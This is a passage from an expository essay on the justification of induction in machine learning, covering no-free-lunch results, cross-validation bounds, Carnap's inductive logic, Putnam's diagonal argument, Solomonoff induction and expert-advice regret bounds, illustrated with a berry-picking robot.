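Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to argue that cross-validation is subject to the no-free-lunch rule, though many people had thought it exempt. They argued that in practice too it cannot be good under an arbitrary prior. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, applied a broader class of cross-validation procedures to their simple problem. He found that cross-validation can give the expected results on simple examples when "used more strictly". The two papers can both be right, because Goutte's is about how to carry out cross-validation on a given problem, and a method can succeed on problems that suit it without contradicting a theorem about all problems taken together.

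### Why guarantees from random samples do not conflict with the theorem

Learning theorists do have a guarantee for cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove one for a simple version in which m algorithms train on the first half of n examples. The rule then keeps whichever resulting hypothesis makes the fewest mistakes on the second half. If the examples are i.i.d., then

expected error of the hypothesis kept ≤ lowest expected error among the m algorithms + √(log m / n),

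where log is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 algorithms and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026. The rule's expected error is then at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best algorithm in the pool. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation ends up close to the worst.

This seems to contradict Wolpert. One difference is that the guarantee counts seen inputs as well as unseen ones, but including the seen inputs often barely changes the expected error. For example, if each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally probable, and the learner has fewer than a million examples, the expected error over all inputs differs from the expected error over unseen inputs by less than about one in a million.

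The better explanation is that the guarantee is only relative to the hypotheses in the learner's pool. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the rule that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors with the rule that picks the one with the most. Under Wolpert's uniform distribution, every hypothesis in the pool performs about as well as guessing, so the learner's choice makes almost no difference. They also show that when samples are large and repeated inputs are rare, picking the worst performer can beat picking the best only if no hypothesis in the pool is much better than guessing. Random sampling therefore gives cross-validation a real advantage whenever the pool contains a hypothesis that is much better than guessing.

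Wolpert also objects that such guarantees hold the target fixed, though nobody knows it, and average over samples, though the learner already has a particular one. Suppose a hypothesis chosen in advance is tested on 20 different inputs and gets them all right. If all targets were equally probable, the chance of this would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, so the guarantee correctly implies that such misleading results are rare. But when one occurs, the expected error on unseen inputs is still ½. We need probabilities for the targets to work out what a result means once we have it.

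A more immediate difficulty for the berry robot is that the guarantee covers only new draws from the same source. Held-out berries from the first valley can show how well a rule will do on other berries from that valley. In the second valley, outcomes may differ from those in the test, and anti-cross-validation wins in the cases in the table where they do.

### The same count for learning to learn

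The theorem also applies to a machine that tries to learn from long experience which methods suit its environment. Wolpert considers recording how algorithms perform on real problems and training a program on these records to recommend algorithms for new ones. The theorem applies to this program because it is also a learner.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this result by counting. The count behind their 19-number example works for any finite case. With n inputs, k outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular output at any particular unseen input. Now suppose that a learner faces N prediction problems in turn, each with n inputs and k outputs, and, very generously, that it sees the whole correct function for each past problem. After m problems, there are k^((N−m)n) ways to complete the list. For each of the k^n possible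 functions, the same number of these, k^((N−m−1)n), put that function next.

This result is called the meta-no-free-lunch corollary, and its proof takes one step. If every possible function has its own number, the list of problems assigns a number to each position, so the list is a function with N inputs and k^n possible outputs. The count for ordinary functions therefore applies to it.

Suppose that mushrooms, nuts and berries each come in red and blue, and that each colour of each food may be edible or not. There are then four possible rules for each food and 4³ = 64 possible lists of three rules. The robot discovers that red mushrooms are edible and blue ones are not, and then that the same is true of nuts. Four lists remain, one for each possible rule about berries. If the robot gave all 64 lists the same probability at the start, these four are still equally probable, so it has learned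 nothing about berries.

People often reply, much as Yudkowsky did, that evolution has already solved this problem by giving animals a good bias. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea in a toy model with an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors give the right answers for those three.

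On the fourth day a new number arrives. If the first creatures were a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in nineteen gives the right answer, which is no better than chance. Even after eighteen different numbers, when the survivors have been right about all eighteen, only one in nineteen is right about the last number. If an old number comes up again, every survivor passes, so selection prepares the population for tests that recur. Selection in this model works exactly like Bayes' rule, with the initial population as the prior.

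Real evolution did not start from such a population. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common from the beginning. Selection could build on this bias, but it did not create it. The model leaves out nearly all of biology, and we cannot use it to judge how good our inherited biases are, but it does show that selection alone cannot explain them. The researchers also propose a specific starting bias towards short programs.

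### What a learner can prove if its tasks share a source

A learner can acquire a useful bias if it is entitled to assume something about where its tasks come from. Baxter (2011) proves such a theorem in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. In his model, a task is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, and an environment is a probability distribution Q over tasks. In his handwriting example, telling "A" from all other characters is one task and telling "B" from all others is another. Straightening slightly rotated characters first would help with every task in that environment.

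Baxter represents a bias as a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses the learner will consider. The designer supplies a family of such spaces. The learner receives n tasks drawn independently from Q, with m examples of each, and looks for a space that contains a good hypothesis for every task. To evaluate a space, it finds the lowest training error that any hypothesis in the space achieves on each task, then averages these errors over the tasks.

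Baxter proves that if n and m are large enough, this average is a reliable guide to new tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every space in the family satisfies

expected lowest error on a new task from Q ≤ average lowest error on the training tasks + ε.

For n to be large enough, it must be at least

(256 / ε²) × log(8C / δ),

where C measures the richness of the family and cannot be less than 1. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 130,000 tasks even if C is 1, and each task needs at least 6,400 examples. The berry robot has had two tasks. These numbers are sufficient, though, and Baxter does not claim that they are necessary. He mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

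Learning many tasks together can also reduce the number of examples that each one needs. When a learner uses a neural network to find useful features for n tasks, Baxter's upper bound on the examples per task grows in proportion to a + b/n. Here a reflects how many examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b reflects the complexity of the possible feature sets. The b/n term shrinks as n increases because the examples needed to find the features are spread over more tasks.

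The theorem does not contradict the meta-no-free-lunch corollary. If Q gave every possible function the same probability, Baxter's inequality would still hold, but no small hypothesis space would do well on a large set of training tasks, so there would be no success to carry over to new tasks.

The guarantee is also an average, so a machine may still do very badly on some tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit how common such tasks can be. For example, if the expected lowest error is 5%, at most one task in ten can have a lowest error of 50% or more. This risk matters less for a machine that will do thousands of tasks than for one that will do a single important task.

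The theorem depends on new tasks coming from Q. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) describes a Bayesian version of the model, and its central assumption is likewise that the learner's problems all belong to one environment. If the robot had trained in enough valleys chosen at random from a large set, the theorem would cover another valley chosen in the same way, but not one chosen because it was unlike the others. The robot cannot discover from its training tasks which kind of valley it will enter next, because that depends on how the next task is chosen.

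### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is too much to demand a method that works without assumptions. When the user supplies the model, we can reasonably ask the algorithm to do as well as possible with that model. On this view, the cross-validation guarantee justifies cross-validation relative to its pool, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for anti-cross-validation.

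The same goes for other algorithms. If a prior accurately expresses someone's beliefs, then no method has a lower expected error, judged by those beliefs, than Bayesian learning with that prior. For an algorithm that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, a bound like the one for cross-validation limits how much worse its choice can be than the best hypothesis in its model. So if we have reason to believe that the model contains a good hypothesis, we have reason to trust the algorithm.

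This reply draws on an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thinks Hume made a logical slip. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature, just as every lock needs a key but no single key has to open them all. If Sober is right, a designer can stop looking for a general guarantee that the world is learnable and can defend specific assumptions about each problem instead.

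Those assumptions need support too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that a local view of induction does not escape Hume's sceptical argument. Justifying a model may require an earlier inference with assumptions of its own. They expect this chain of inferences to lead outside machine learning quickly, since people usually get their models from elsewhere, and the ordinary problem of induction remains there. They also admit that their guarantees depend on the i.i.d. assumption or something close to it.

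Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, adds another complication. These networks often have so many adjustable weights that they can represent almost any continuous function, so the model itself rules out very little. The bias seems to come partly from the training procedure, which tends to find solutions that are simple in certain ways. A designer therefore cannot tell what such a system assumes from the model alone.

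A model of colour rules and a model of slope rules are equally good inputs to the berry robot's algorithm. With either one, the algorithm finds a rule that makes no mistakes in the first valley and has a guarantee for further berries from that valley. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can tell the designer to use whichever model the designer has reason to believe in. They do not say where a reason about the second valley would come from, and they did not set out to.

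### Norton's local facts

John Norton's material theory of induction, which holds that good inductions rest on facts about their particular subject, bears on where such a reason could come from. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton claims that the theory dissolves Hume's problem, because the circle and the regress both come from trying to justify a universal rule of induction, and on his theory there are no such rules.

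Norton's theory helps with an old puzzle from John Stuart Mill, who asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation while in other cases a vast number is not. Norton answers that background facts make the difference. If a botanist knows that all plants of a species produce the same poison, one poisonous berry is enough to show that the whole species is poisonous. If the poison varies with the soil, a thousand safe berries from one slope are little evidence about berries from the next.

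Each background fact needs support from others, so some critics expect an endless chain of ever more general facts. Norton answers that support in a mature science forms a dense tangle rather than rising through levels of generality, so tracing it back only leads through the rest of the science.

Critics also ask how such a tangle could begin. Norton answers that scientists adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to support an inference, and must later find independent evidence for it. He accepts that the tangle contains circles, but thinks a critic has to show that a particular circle is harmful, either because it produces a contradiction or because it leaves matters undetermined. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that he escapes the regress. They also keep general procedures that take local assumptions as inputs, whereas he rejects every universal formal scheme for induction, including the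 Bayesian one.

Whether or not Norton has answered Hume, he describes well how a person might defend the colour rule. A chemist might find that the red pigment forms only after the plant has broken down its poison. That fact would support "red berries are edible" on slopes where nobody had tasted any, provided that the plants in the second valley have the same chemistry. Norton would allow the robot's designer to adopt the shared chemistry as a provisional hypothesis, but he also requires someone to find evidence for it later. If nobody can examine a plant from the second valley before the robot starts work, people will be eating the berries while the hypothesis is still provisional.

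## Building the choice in as a prior

A robot's designer has to give it a rule for generalising before it has any experience. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on the logic of induction from 1942 until his death in 1970, hoped that reason alone would narrow the choice of rule. He suggested that thinking about how to design a robot might help us find the rules of rational belief, which people could then follow as far as their limited abilities allow.

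### Carnap's robot

Carnap's robot starts with a prior and changes its probabilities only in response to observations. The prior must obey the laws of probability and must not give any possible outcome a probability of zero. It must also make no distinction between objects the robot knows nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that this last requirement is the same as de Finetti's exchangeability.

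Very different priors satisfy these conditions. Suppose the robot will draw four balls, each red or blue, giving 16 possible sequences. If it assigns every sequence the same probability, then after three red balls it still assigns red and blue equal probability for the fourth, so it has learned nothing, like the learner in the 19-number example.

Carnap proposed another prior in 1950. It divides the probability equally among the five possible totals (no red balls, one, two, three or four), and then divides each share equally among the sequences with that total. Four reds in a row get the whole of one share, or 1/5. Three reds followed by a blue get only 1/20, because three other sequences contain exactly one blue ball. After three reds, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the fourth ball will be red. The robot now predicts that the run will continue, but only because Carnap's prior favours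 uniform sequences.

Two years later he put such priors on a single scale. If there are k colours, and n_i of the n balls drawn so far have colour i, then

probability that the next ball has colour i = (n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The number λ is how many imaginary draws, divided equally among the colours, the robot adds to the real ones. The larger λ is, the more real draws it takes to move the robot away from equal probabilities. The following results are for two colours when 90% of the balls drawn so far are red.

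| λ | Probability of red after 9 reds in 10 draws | After 90 reds in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| growing without limit | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0.50 |

With λ = 0, the robot uses the observed frequency as its probability, so after a single red ball it is certain that the next will be red. With λ = 2, it follows Laplace's rule of succession. As λ grows, it learns less from each ball, and in the limit it learns nothing.

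### Could the robot set λ from its own record?

At first Carnap thought that people could use experience to choose an inductive method. He wrote that someone may change it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile", after using it for a while and finding a better one. But a robot that does this needs a rule for judging which method has done better.

Suppose a designer gives λ = 2 and λ = 20 equal prior probability and has the robot update by Bayes' rule. After nine reds and one blue, the probability of the observed sequence is about 0.0091 under λ = 2 and about 0.0024 under λ = 20, so the odds move to about 3.7 to 1 in favour of λ = 2. The robot averages the two predictions with these weights and predicts red for the next ball with probability 0.79.

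Using experience to set λ in this way is itself an inductive method with its own prior, because the designer could have written down, before the first draw, what the robot would predict after every possible sequence. Another designer could build a robot that swaps the two weights, so that the λ with the worse record counts for more, and after the same ten draws that robot would arrive at 0.68. Choosing between the two robots by their records requires yet another rule, and the meta-no-free-lunch corollary applies to that rule too.

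Carnap later retreated from his comparison with saws and cars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think it better to choose a method on principle, as part of choosing a theoretical framework. He kept looking for more rules of rationality, but those he had found still allowed infinitely many priors. In 1950 he had pointed out that, for any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some possible worlds.

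For some very simple patterns, no choice of λ would help. If the balls come out red, blue, red, blue and so on, then after every even number of draws the formula gives exactly ½, whatever λ is. The robot counts colours and ignores their order, so it never learns that they alternate.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A designer might respond by building a machine that can learn many more kinds of pattern. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought Carnap was aiming for a "universal learning machine" and argued that no such machine is possible.

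In 1963, Putnam thought a universal machine should be able to learn any computable pattern, that is, any sequence a computer program could print. After enough observations, the probability it gives the correct next symbol should rise above ½ and stay there. The machine must also be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could build it even with unlimited time and memory.

Given any computable machine, we can construct a sequence that it fails to learn:

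1. Ask the machine for the probability that the first ball is red. If the answer is above ½, make the ball blue. Otherwise make it red.
2. Show the machine that ball and ask about the next one.
3. Choose the next colour in the same way, and continue without end.

The machine never gives the actual colour a probability above ½. A program can carry out these steps because the machine's answers are computable, so the sequence is a computable pattern that the machine does not learn.

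Carnap's robot with λ = 2, for example, starts by giving red a probability of ½, so the first ball is red. It then gives red 2/3, so the second ball is blue. The probability of red returns to ½, so the third ball is red, and then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is blue. The same steps produce this alternating sequence for every finite λ above zero. A designer could add a rule for alternating colours, but someone could then run the steps against the improved machine and find another sequence that it cannot learn.

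Wolpert's theorem averages over all targets, most of which look like noise, whereas Putnam's result concerns sequences orderly enough for a program to print. For each machine, a program only slightly longer than the machine's own code can perfectly predict the sequence on which the machine fails.

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that objects are ordered. When he did consider order, he wanted to allow only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This rule allows alternation but excludes Putnam's example of red at every prime-numbered position. Putnam had argued that scientists could discover the prime-number law, so an adequate account of their methods should allow for it. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously.

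Putnam thought that scientists escape his argument because they propose theories. They can use the first theory proposed that fits all the data, and replace it when it fails. If the true theory is computable and somebody eventually proposes it, they will come to use it and keep it. Sterkenburg, following Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. Putnam's scientists receive their theories from outside the method, and a Bayesian could receive hypotheses from outside too. If we count the source of theories as part of the method, the whole method is either not computable or leaves out some computable pattern. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every kind of learning machine, not only to Carnap's.

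### A mixture over all programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed another kind of universal predictor in 1964, in which the learner averages the predictions of all programs instead of choosing one. Leonid Levin later made the idea precise.

Suppose that each program i gives every finite sequence x of 0s and 1s a probability ν_i(x), and that the learner gives the program a positive weight w_i. The weights add up to at most one. The mixture is

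ξ(x) = w_1 ν_1(x) + w_2 ν_2(x) + w_3 ν_3(x) + …

The learner's probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x followed by 1) divided by ξ(x). This is equivalent to updating the weights by Bayes' rule after each symbol.

The theory measures errors with log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses one bit if p was ½ and two bits if p was ¼. Over a whole sequence x, the losses add up to log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the probability the predictor gave to x.

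Since w_i ν_i(x) is one of the terms in the sum, ξ(x) cannot be smaller than it. It follows that

total loss of the mixture − total loss of program i ≤ log₂(1/w_i).

For a program with weight 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits, however long the sequence. If that program always predicts correctly and with certainty, it loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most ten bits in total. The mixture can therefore give the actual outcome a probability of ½ or less at most ten times. The ten-bit limit holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent has chosen to cause errors, so the cases need not be i.i.d.

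Solomonoff's weights come from an imaginary experiment in which someone feeds coin tosses into a computer as if they were a program. A program's weight is the probability of tossing it, which for a 20-bit program is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Each additional bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes two claims about such a mixture. One is that it is reliable, because its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. We cannot check whether nature works that way. The other is that it is optimal, because it does about as well as any method people could use. That claim depends only on our own methods being computable, not on any assumption about nature.

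### Why the mixture does not escape Putnam

The mixture learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. The practical obstacle is that some programs stall, running forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Levin therefore included programs that may stall, because a machine can list the full set but cannot list only the programs that never stall. As a result, the probabilities of 0 and 1 may add up to less than one.

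A machine can calculate closer and closer lower estimates of the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence. The mixture belongs to Levin's wider class and does about as well as any other member. This seemed to avoid Putnam's argument.

Sterkenburg shows that the problem returns when we calculate a prediction. A prediction is one probability divided by another, and the estimates of both keep rising as the calculation continues. Their ratio can rise or fall, so we can't tell from the calculation so far how close the ratio is to its final value.

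He proves that no calculation can approach these predictions steadily from below. If one could, a program could print 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above ½, then print a 0 and start again, repeating this forever. The sequence would be computable, but the mixture's predictions would never settle on it, which contradicts the fact that the mixture learns every computable sequence.

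We could relax the standard and accept any predictor whose estimates eventually settle, even if nobody can tell when. But then we must count every predictor of that kind as a possible method, and a version of Putnam's argument shows that none of them is optimal within that class. Sterkenburg shows that the same is true at every higher level of computability.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that rivals of this kind have little practical importance. A rival would have to wait for even the slowest programs of a given length to finish before it could construct a sequence that defeats the mixture. This wait grows with program length faster than any computable function. Among the simplest idealised computers with five internal states, the slowest one that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Researchers know of one with six states whose running time is too large to write out in ordinary notation.

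This is a good reason not to worry about such rivals, but it does not make the mixture a workable method. Anyone who uses it must stop the calculation at some point. If they stop according to a computable rule, they have an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's steps produce a sequence that it cannot learn. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a rival with about the same running time can beat such a predictor without limit by confidently predicting the opposite.

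### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the rule "south-slope berries are edible" is nine bits shorter than "red berries are edible" in one language and nine bits longer in another. Each language gives its shorter rule 2^9 = 512 times the weight of the longer one.

Both rules fit every berry in the first valley, so those odds never change there. When the robot meets its first red berry on a north slope, it has to rely on those same odds. If it considers only these two rules, it gives the berry a 0.2% chance of being edible in the language that favours slopes and a 99.8% chance in the one that favours colours.

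Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often point out that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter. The shortest descriptions of a sequence in two languages can therefore differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is. For very long sequences, this is a small fraction of the total. But Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, the difference can be as large as we like if we can choose the languages. In the robot's case, a difference of nine bits is enough to reverse the decision.

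The same freedom weakens the connection with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. Any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always devise a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this. With such a code, the cubic that predicted 9 in the 19-number example could count as simpler than f(x) = x.

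In *Universal prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) concluded that Solomonoff's theory does not justify Occam's razor. He later argued that the guarantee comes from giving every program positive weight, whether or not short programs get the most. The weights do affect how large the loss may be before the learner catches up. But a designer who wants to give more weight to programs that are short in a particular language still has to justify choosing that language.

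Some researchers treat the mixture as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose the right language and limits on computing time. He also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders say that the choice of language hardly matters because all versions of the mixture eventually agree, and that incomputability hardly matters because we can use approximations. But two computable approximations may never agree, so defenders cannot rely on both replies.

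There is some evidence that neural networks prefer simple functions. In 2025 work that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues chose a network's adjustable weights at random and looked at which functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression program could describe briefly came up far more often. They suggest that this bias may help explain why such networks generalise well on real data, which also tends to have structure. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks it identifies one particular bias. Researchers still need to find out which kinds of data it suits.

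### Favouring what the learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity in general with accessibility to a particular learner. They borrow the idea from Schurz, who argued that we need to compete only with methods we could use. For example, it would be unreasonable to fault a forecaster for doing worse than someone who already had next year's sports results.

They measure the accessibility of a piece of information by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. For example, a program might contain the full text of *Hamlet*, a compressed copy, or a short command that downloads the play. If the reader has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The learner's "information vantage point" is everything it can already look up.

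A larger collection is not always more useful. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible book of 410 pages. It includes *Hamlet*, but directions to it would be as complex as the text.

In the formal version, q stands for the learner's stored information, and the predictor M^q is Solomonoff's mixture for a computer that can consult q. A program can use any language or software in q by pointing to it, so the theory's choice of basic computer matters little if the designer already has a suitable language to put in q.

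This gives an answer to the puzzle about the 19 numbers. We can easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. We can't do the same for the cubic until we have seen all three observations, because we would have to put equivalent information into the program ourselves.

Their main result, Theorem 3, compares M^q with any rival predictor μ_p, where p is the rival's code. For every sequence x,

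L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

Here L is total log loss, and c is a constant that depends only on the basic computer. The remaining term is

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ],

where M^(p,q) is the mixture for a computer that can consult both p and q. It measures how many bits of loss the learner would save on x if it could also read the rival's code. In words, a rival can beat M^q only by about as much as its code already contains information about the data that the learner's store does not supply.

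Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and a rival's code contains a list of the results. The rival loses nothing, while M^q will typically lose about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the list contains about 1,000 bits of information about the data. A long list of unrelated coin tosses would contain almost none, so its length would give the rival no advantage.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to generate much new information about the data. If engineers are physical systems that a computer could simulate, they face the same limit. An engineer can give a machine all the information she has, but she cannot invent a code that reliably contains next year's results.

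This is a better reason for a prior than an appeal to abstract simplicity, because it explains why a designer should compare a machine with only some rivals. But which rules a learner can reach depends on the learner, not on the berries. If its designer grew up in the first valley and has a large library about slopes, the slope rule may be easier to reach. Ebtekar and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say we can be sure that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than M^q, but not that M^q will predict accurately.

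### When the early data mislead the learner

Suppose a learner sees 1,000 cases with outcome 0, after which every outcome is 1. The rival "predict 0 for the first 1,000 cases and 1 after that" makes no errors. In one of the codes that Ebtekar and colleagues use, the number 1,000 takes 19 bits. Theorem 3 therefore implies that M^q loses at most about 19 bits over the whole sequence, plus a constant for the rest of the rival's code and for the basic computer. If the misleading run lasted a million cases, the 19 would become 39. So the learner can recover quickly even after a long misleading start.

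But the theorem limits only the total loss, and most of it may fall on the first case after the change. Even ignoring the constant, a limit of 19 bits would allow the learner to give the actual outcome of that case a probability of only about 1 in 500,000. The guarantee is therefore little help to a robot that has to decide whether a particular berry is safe to eat.

To recover, the robot also has to learn the outcomes. If nobody tells it which berries in the second valley were poisonous, its data contain nothing that would correct the slope rule.

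Ebtekar and colleagues describe a way to make the learner less confident at the moment of change. A lifelong learner treats its whole history and the new cases as one sequence. After it has seen n zeros, the probability it assigns to a 1 coming next approaches zero as n grows. A learner that restarts can still look up the old data, but it uses fresh weights for the new cases. Its probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive level, however many zeros the old data contains.

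Restarting gives a separate guarantee for each episode, so the limit on total loss grows with the number of episodes. Lifelong learning is better for minimising total loss. A designer who restarts the robot at the border between the valleys is already treating that border as a place where old patterns may fail, and somebody has to decide which borders to treat this way.

The theorem also applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain learner hedge by giving probabilities close to ½. A robot that must either serve a berry or throw it away cannot hedge. If we count mistakes instead, Putnam's steps produce a sequence on which M^q gets every symbol wrong, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. No computable process could generate the whole sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not think it would arise naturally. They leave a guarantee for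 other losses to future work.

They suggest using M^q to find out what kind of mistake a system is making. Image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background, much as the robot might judge berries by their slope. If M^q would avoid the mistake with the same data and stored information, then a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If M^q would make the same mistake, the designer should ask what people know about birds that the machine does not, and give it that information. Nobody can compute M^q exactly, so a designer would have to estimate whether it would make the mistake.

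## Following whichever method has predicted best

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, accepted that nobody could prove induction reliable. In the 1930s he argued for the weaker claim that if any method of prediction will work, induction will. He compared people who rely on induction to a patient whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him but knows that nothing else could. The patient has a good reason to have the operation even though it may fail.

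Computer scientists later proved a theorem that gives a learner a similar reason to follow the methods with the best track records. The theorem does not assume that a good record will continue. Gerhard Schurz has used this theorem as the basis for an answer to Hume.

### Reichenbach's argument and its gap

Reichenbach's version of induction, called the straight rule, estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far, as Carnap's robot does when λ = 0. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument for it in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. If the frequency settles towards a limit, the straight rule's estimates will eventually come as close to that limit as we like. If it does not, no method could find a limit, because there is none.

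But a method can predict well even when the frequencies have no limit. Take a sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of 1s swings between about a third and two thirds forever, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every symbol. A clairvoyant, if one existed, could do the same for a sequence with no pattern.

Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice the clairvoyant's record and expect her to go on being right. Sterkenburg points out that Reichenbach never made this reply precise, and that it does not seem possible to make one straight rule work on both events and methods at the same time.

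The argument also fails to single out induction. A rule that guesses wildly for the first million rounds and then follows the straight rule finds the same limits. So if long-run success were enough to justify a prediction, any prediction for tomorrow would be justified. A better argument needs a guarantee about a definite number of rounds.

### Prediction with expert advice

The field that supplies this guarantee is called prediction with expert advice. The "experts" can be people, formulas or programs, and together they form the learner's pool. In the version used here, each outcome is 0 or 1, and each round has four steps:

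1. Every method in the pool predicts a number between 0 and 1.
2. The learner predicts the weighted average of those numbers.
3. The outcome arrives, and each method suffers a loss equal to the distance between its prediction and the outcome. So does the learner.
4. The learner multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × loss).

The number η controls how much each loss reduces a method's weight. If η is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, each full unit of loss halves the weight.

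Suppose the berry robot practises in a valley where berries of both colours grow on both slopes, and somebody tells it after each prediction whether the berry was edible. Its pool contains the colour rule, the slope rule and a method that always predicts "edible". An edible berry counts as 1, and all three weights start at 1.

| Round | Berry | Colour rule | Slope rule | Always edible | Learner | Outcome | New weights, in the same order |
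|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, north | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1, ½, 1 |
| 2 | blue, south | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 1, ¼, ½ |
| 3 | red, north | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | ½, ¼, ¼ |

In round 2, for example, the weights add up to 2.5. The two methods that predict "edible" hold 1.5, so the learner predicts 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. The berry is inedible, so the learner's loss is 0.60, and it halves the weights of those two methods.

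Over the three rounds, the colour rule loses 1 and each of the others loses 2. The learner loses 0.33 + 0.60 + 0.86 = 1.79. Its regret, meaning its total loss minus that of the best method in the pool, is 0.79.

### The regret bound

With N methods and T rounds, the learner can choose η so that

regret ≤ √((T/2) × ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 34, or 3.4 percentage points per round. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 107, or 1.1 points per round. A large pool costs surprisingly little: with 1,000 methods instead of 10, the limit for 1,000 rounds rises only from 34 to 59.

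The proof follows the total of the weights, W, which starts at N. If the best method's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), so W cannot end up smaller than that. On the other side, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that a round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's losses add up to L, then W ends at no more than N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

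L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad methods. A large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound above. For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this η is about 0.136.

Nothing in the proof restricts the outcomes. They need not be i.i.d., and an opponent may even choose each one after seeing the learner's prediction. The other conditions are stricter:

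- The pool is finite, and the learner sees every method's prediction before making its own.
- Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Absolute and squared distance both qualify.
- After every round, the learner finds out enough to score every method in the pool.

Choosing η this way also requires knowing T in advance. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, avoids this by shrinking η over the rounds. His simplified bound is 1.77 × √(ln N / T) per round, or about 85 in total for the same example.

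Sterkenburg notes that for losses of this general kind, no learner can guarantee that its regret per round shrinks faster than √(ln N / T). Some losses allow a much better guarantee. Under log loss with η = 1, the weights are those of Bayes' rule with equal priors, and the total regret is at most ln N, however many rounds there are. Solomonoff's mixture has the same guarantee, but here the pool is finite and a computer can run it.

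### Why the learner must not simply copy the leader

A simpler approach is to copy whichever method has the lowest loss so far. This often works well, especially if one method takes the lead early and keeps it. But suppose the pool contains "always 0" and "always 1", the learner copies "always 0" when the two are tied, and the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The learner starts by copying "always 0" and is wrong. "Always 1" now leads, so the learner copies it and is wrong again. The two methods are then tied, and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 rounds, each method has made 500 mistakes and the learner has made 1,000. On the same sequence, a learner with exponential weights has a total loss of about 509, because its predictions stay close to ½.

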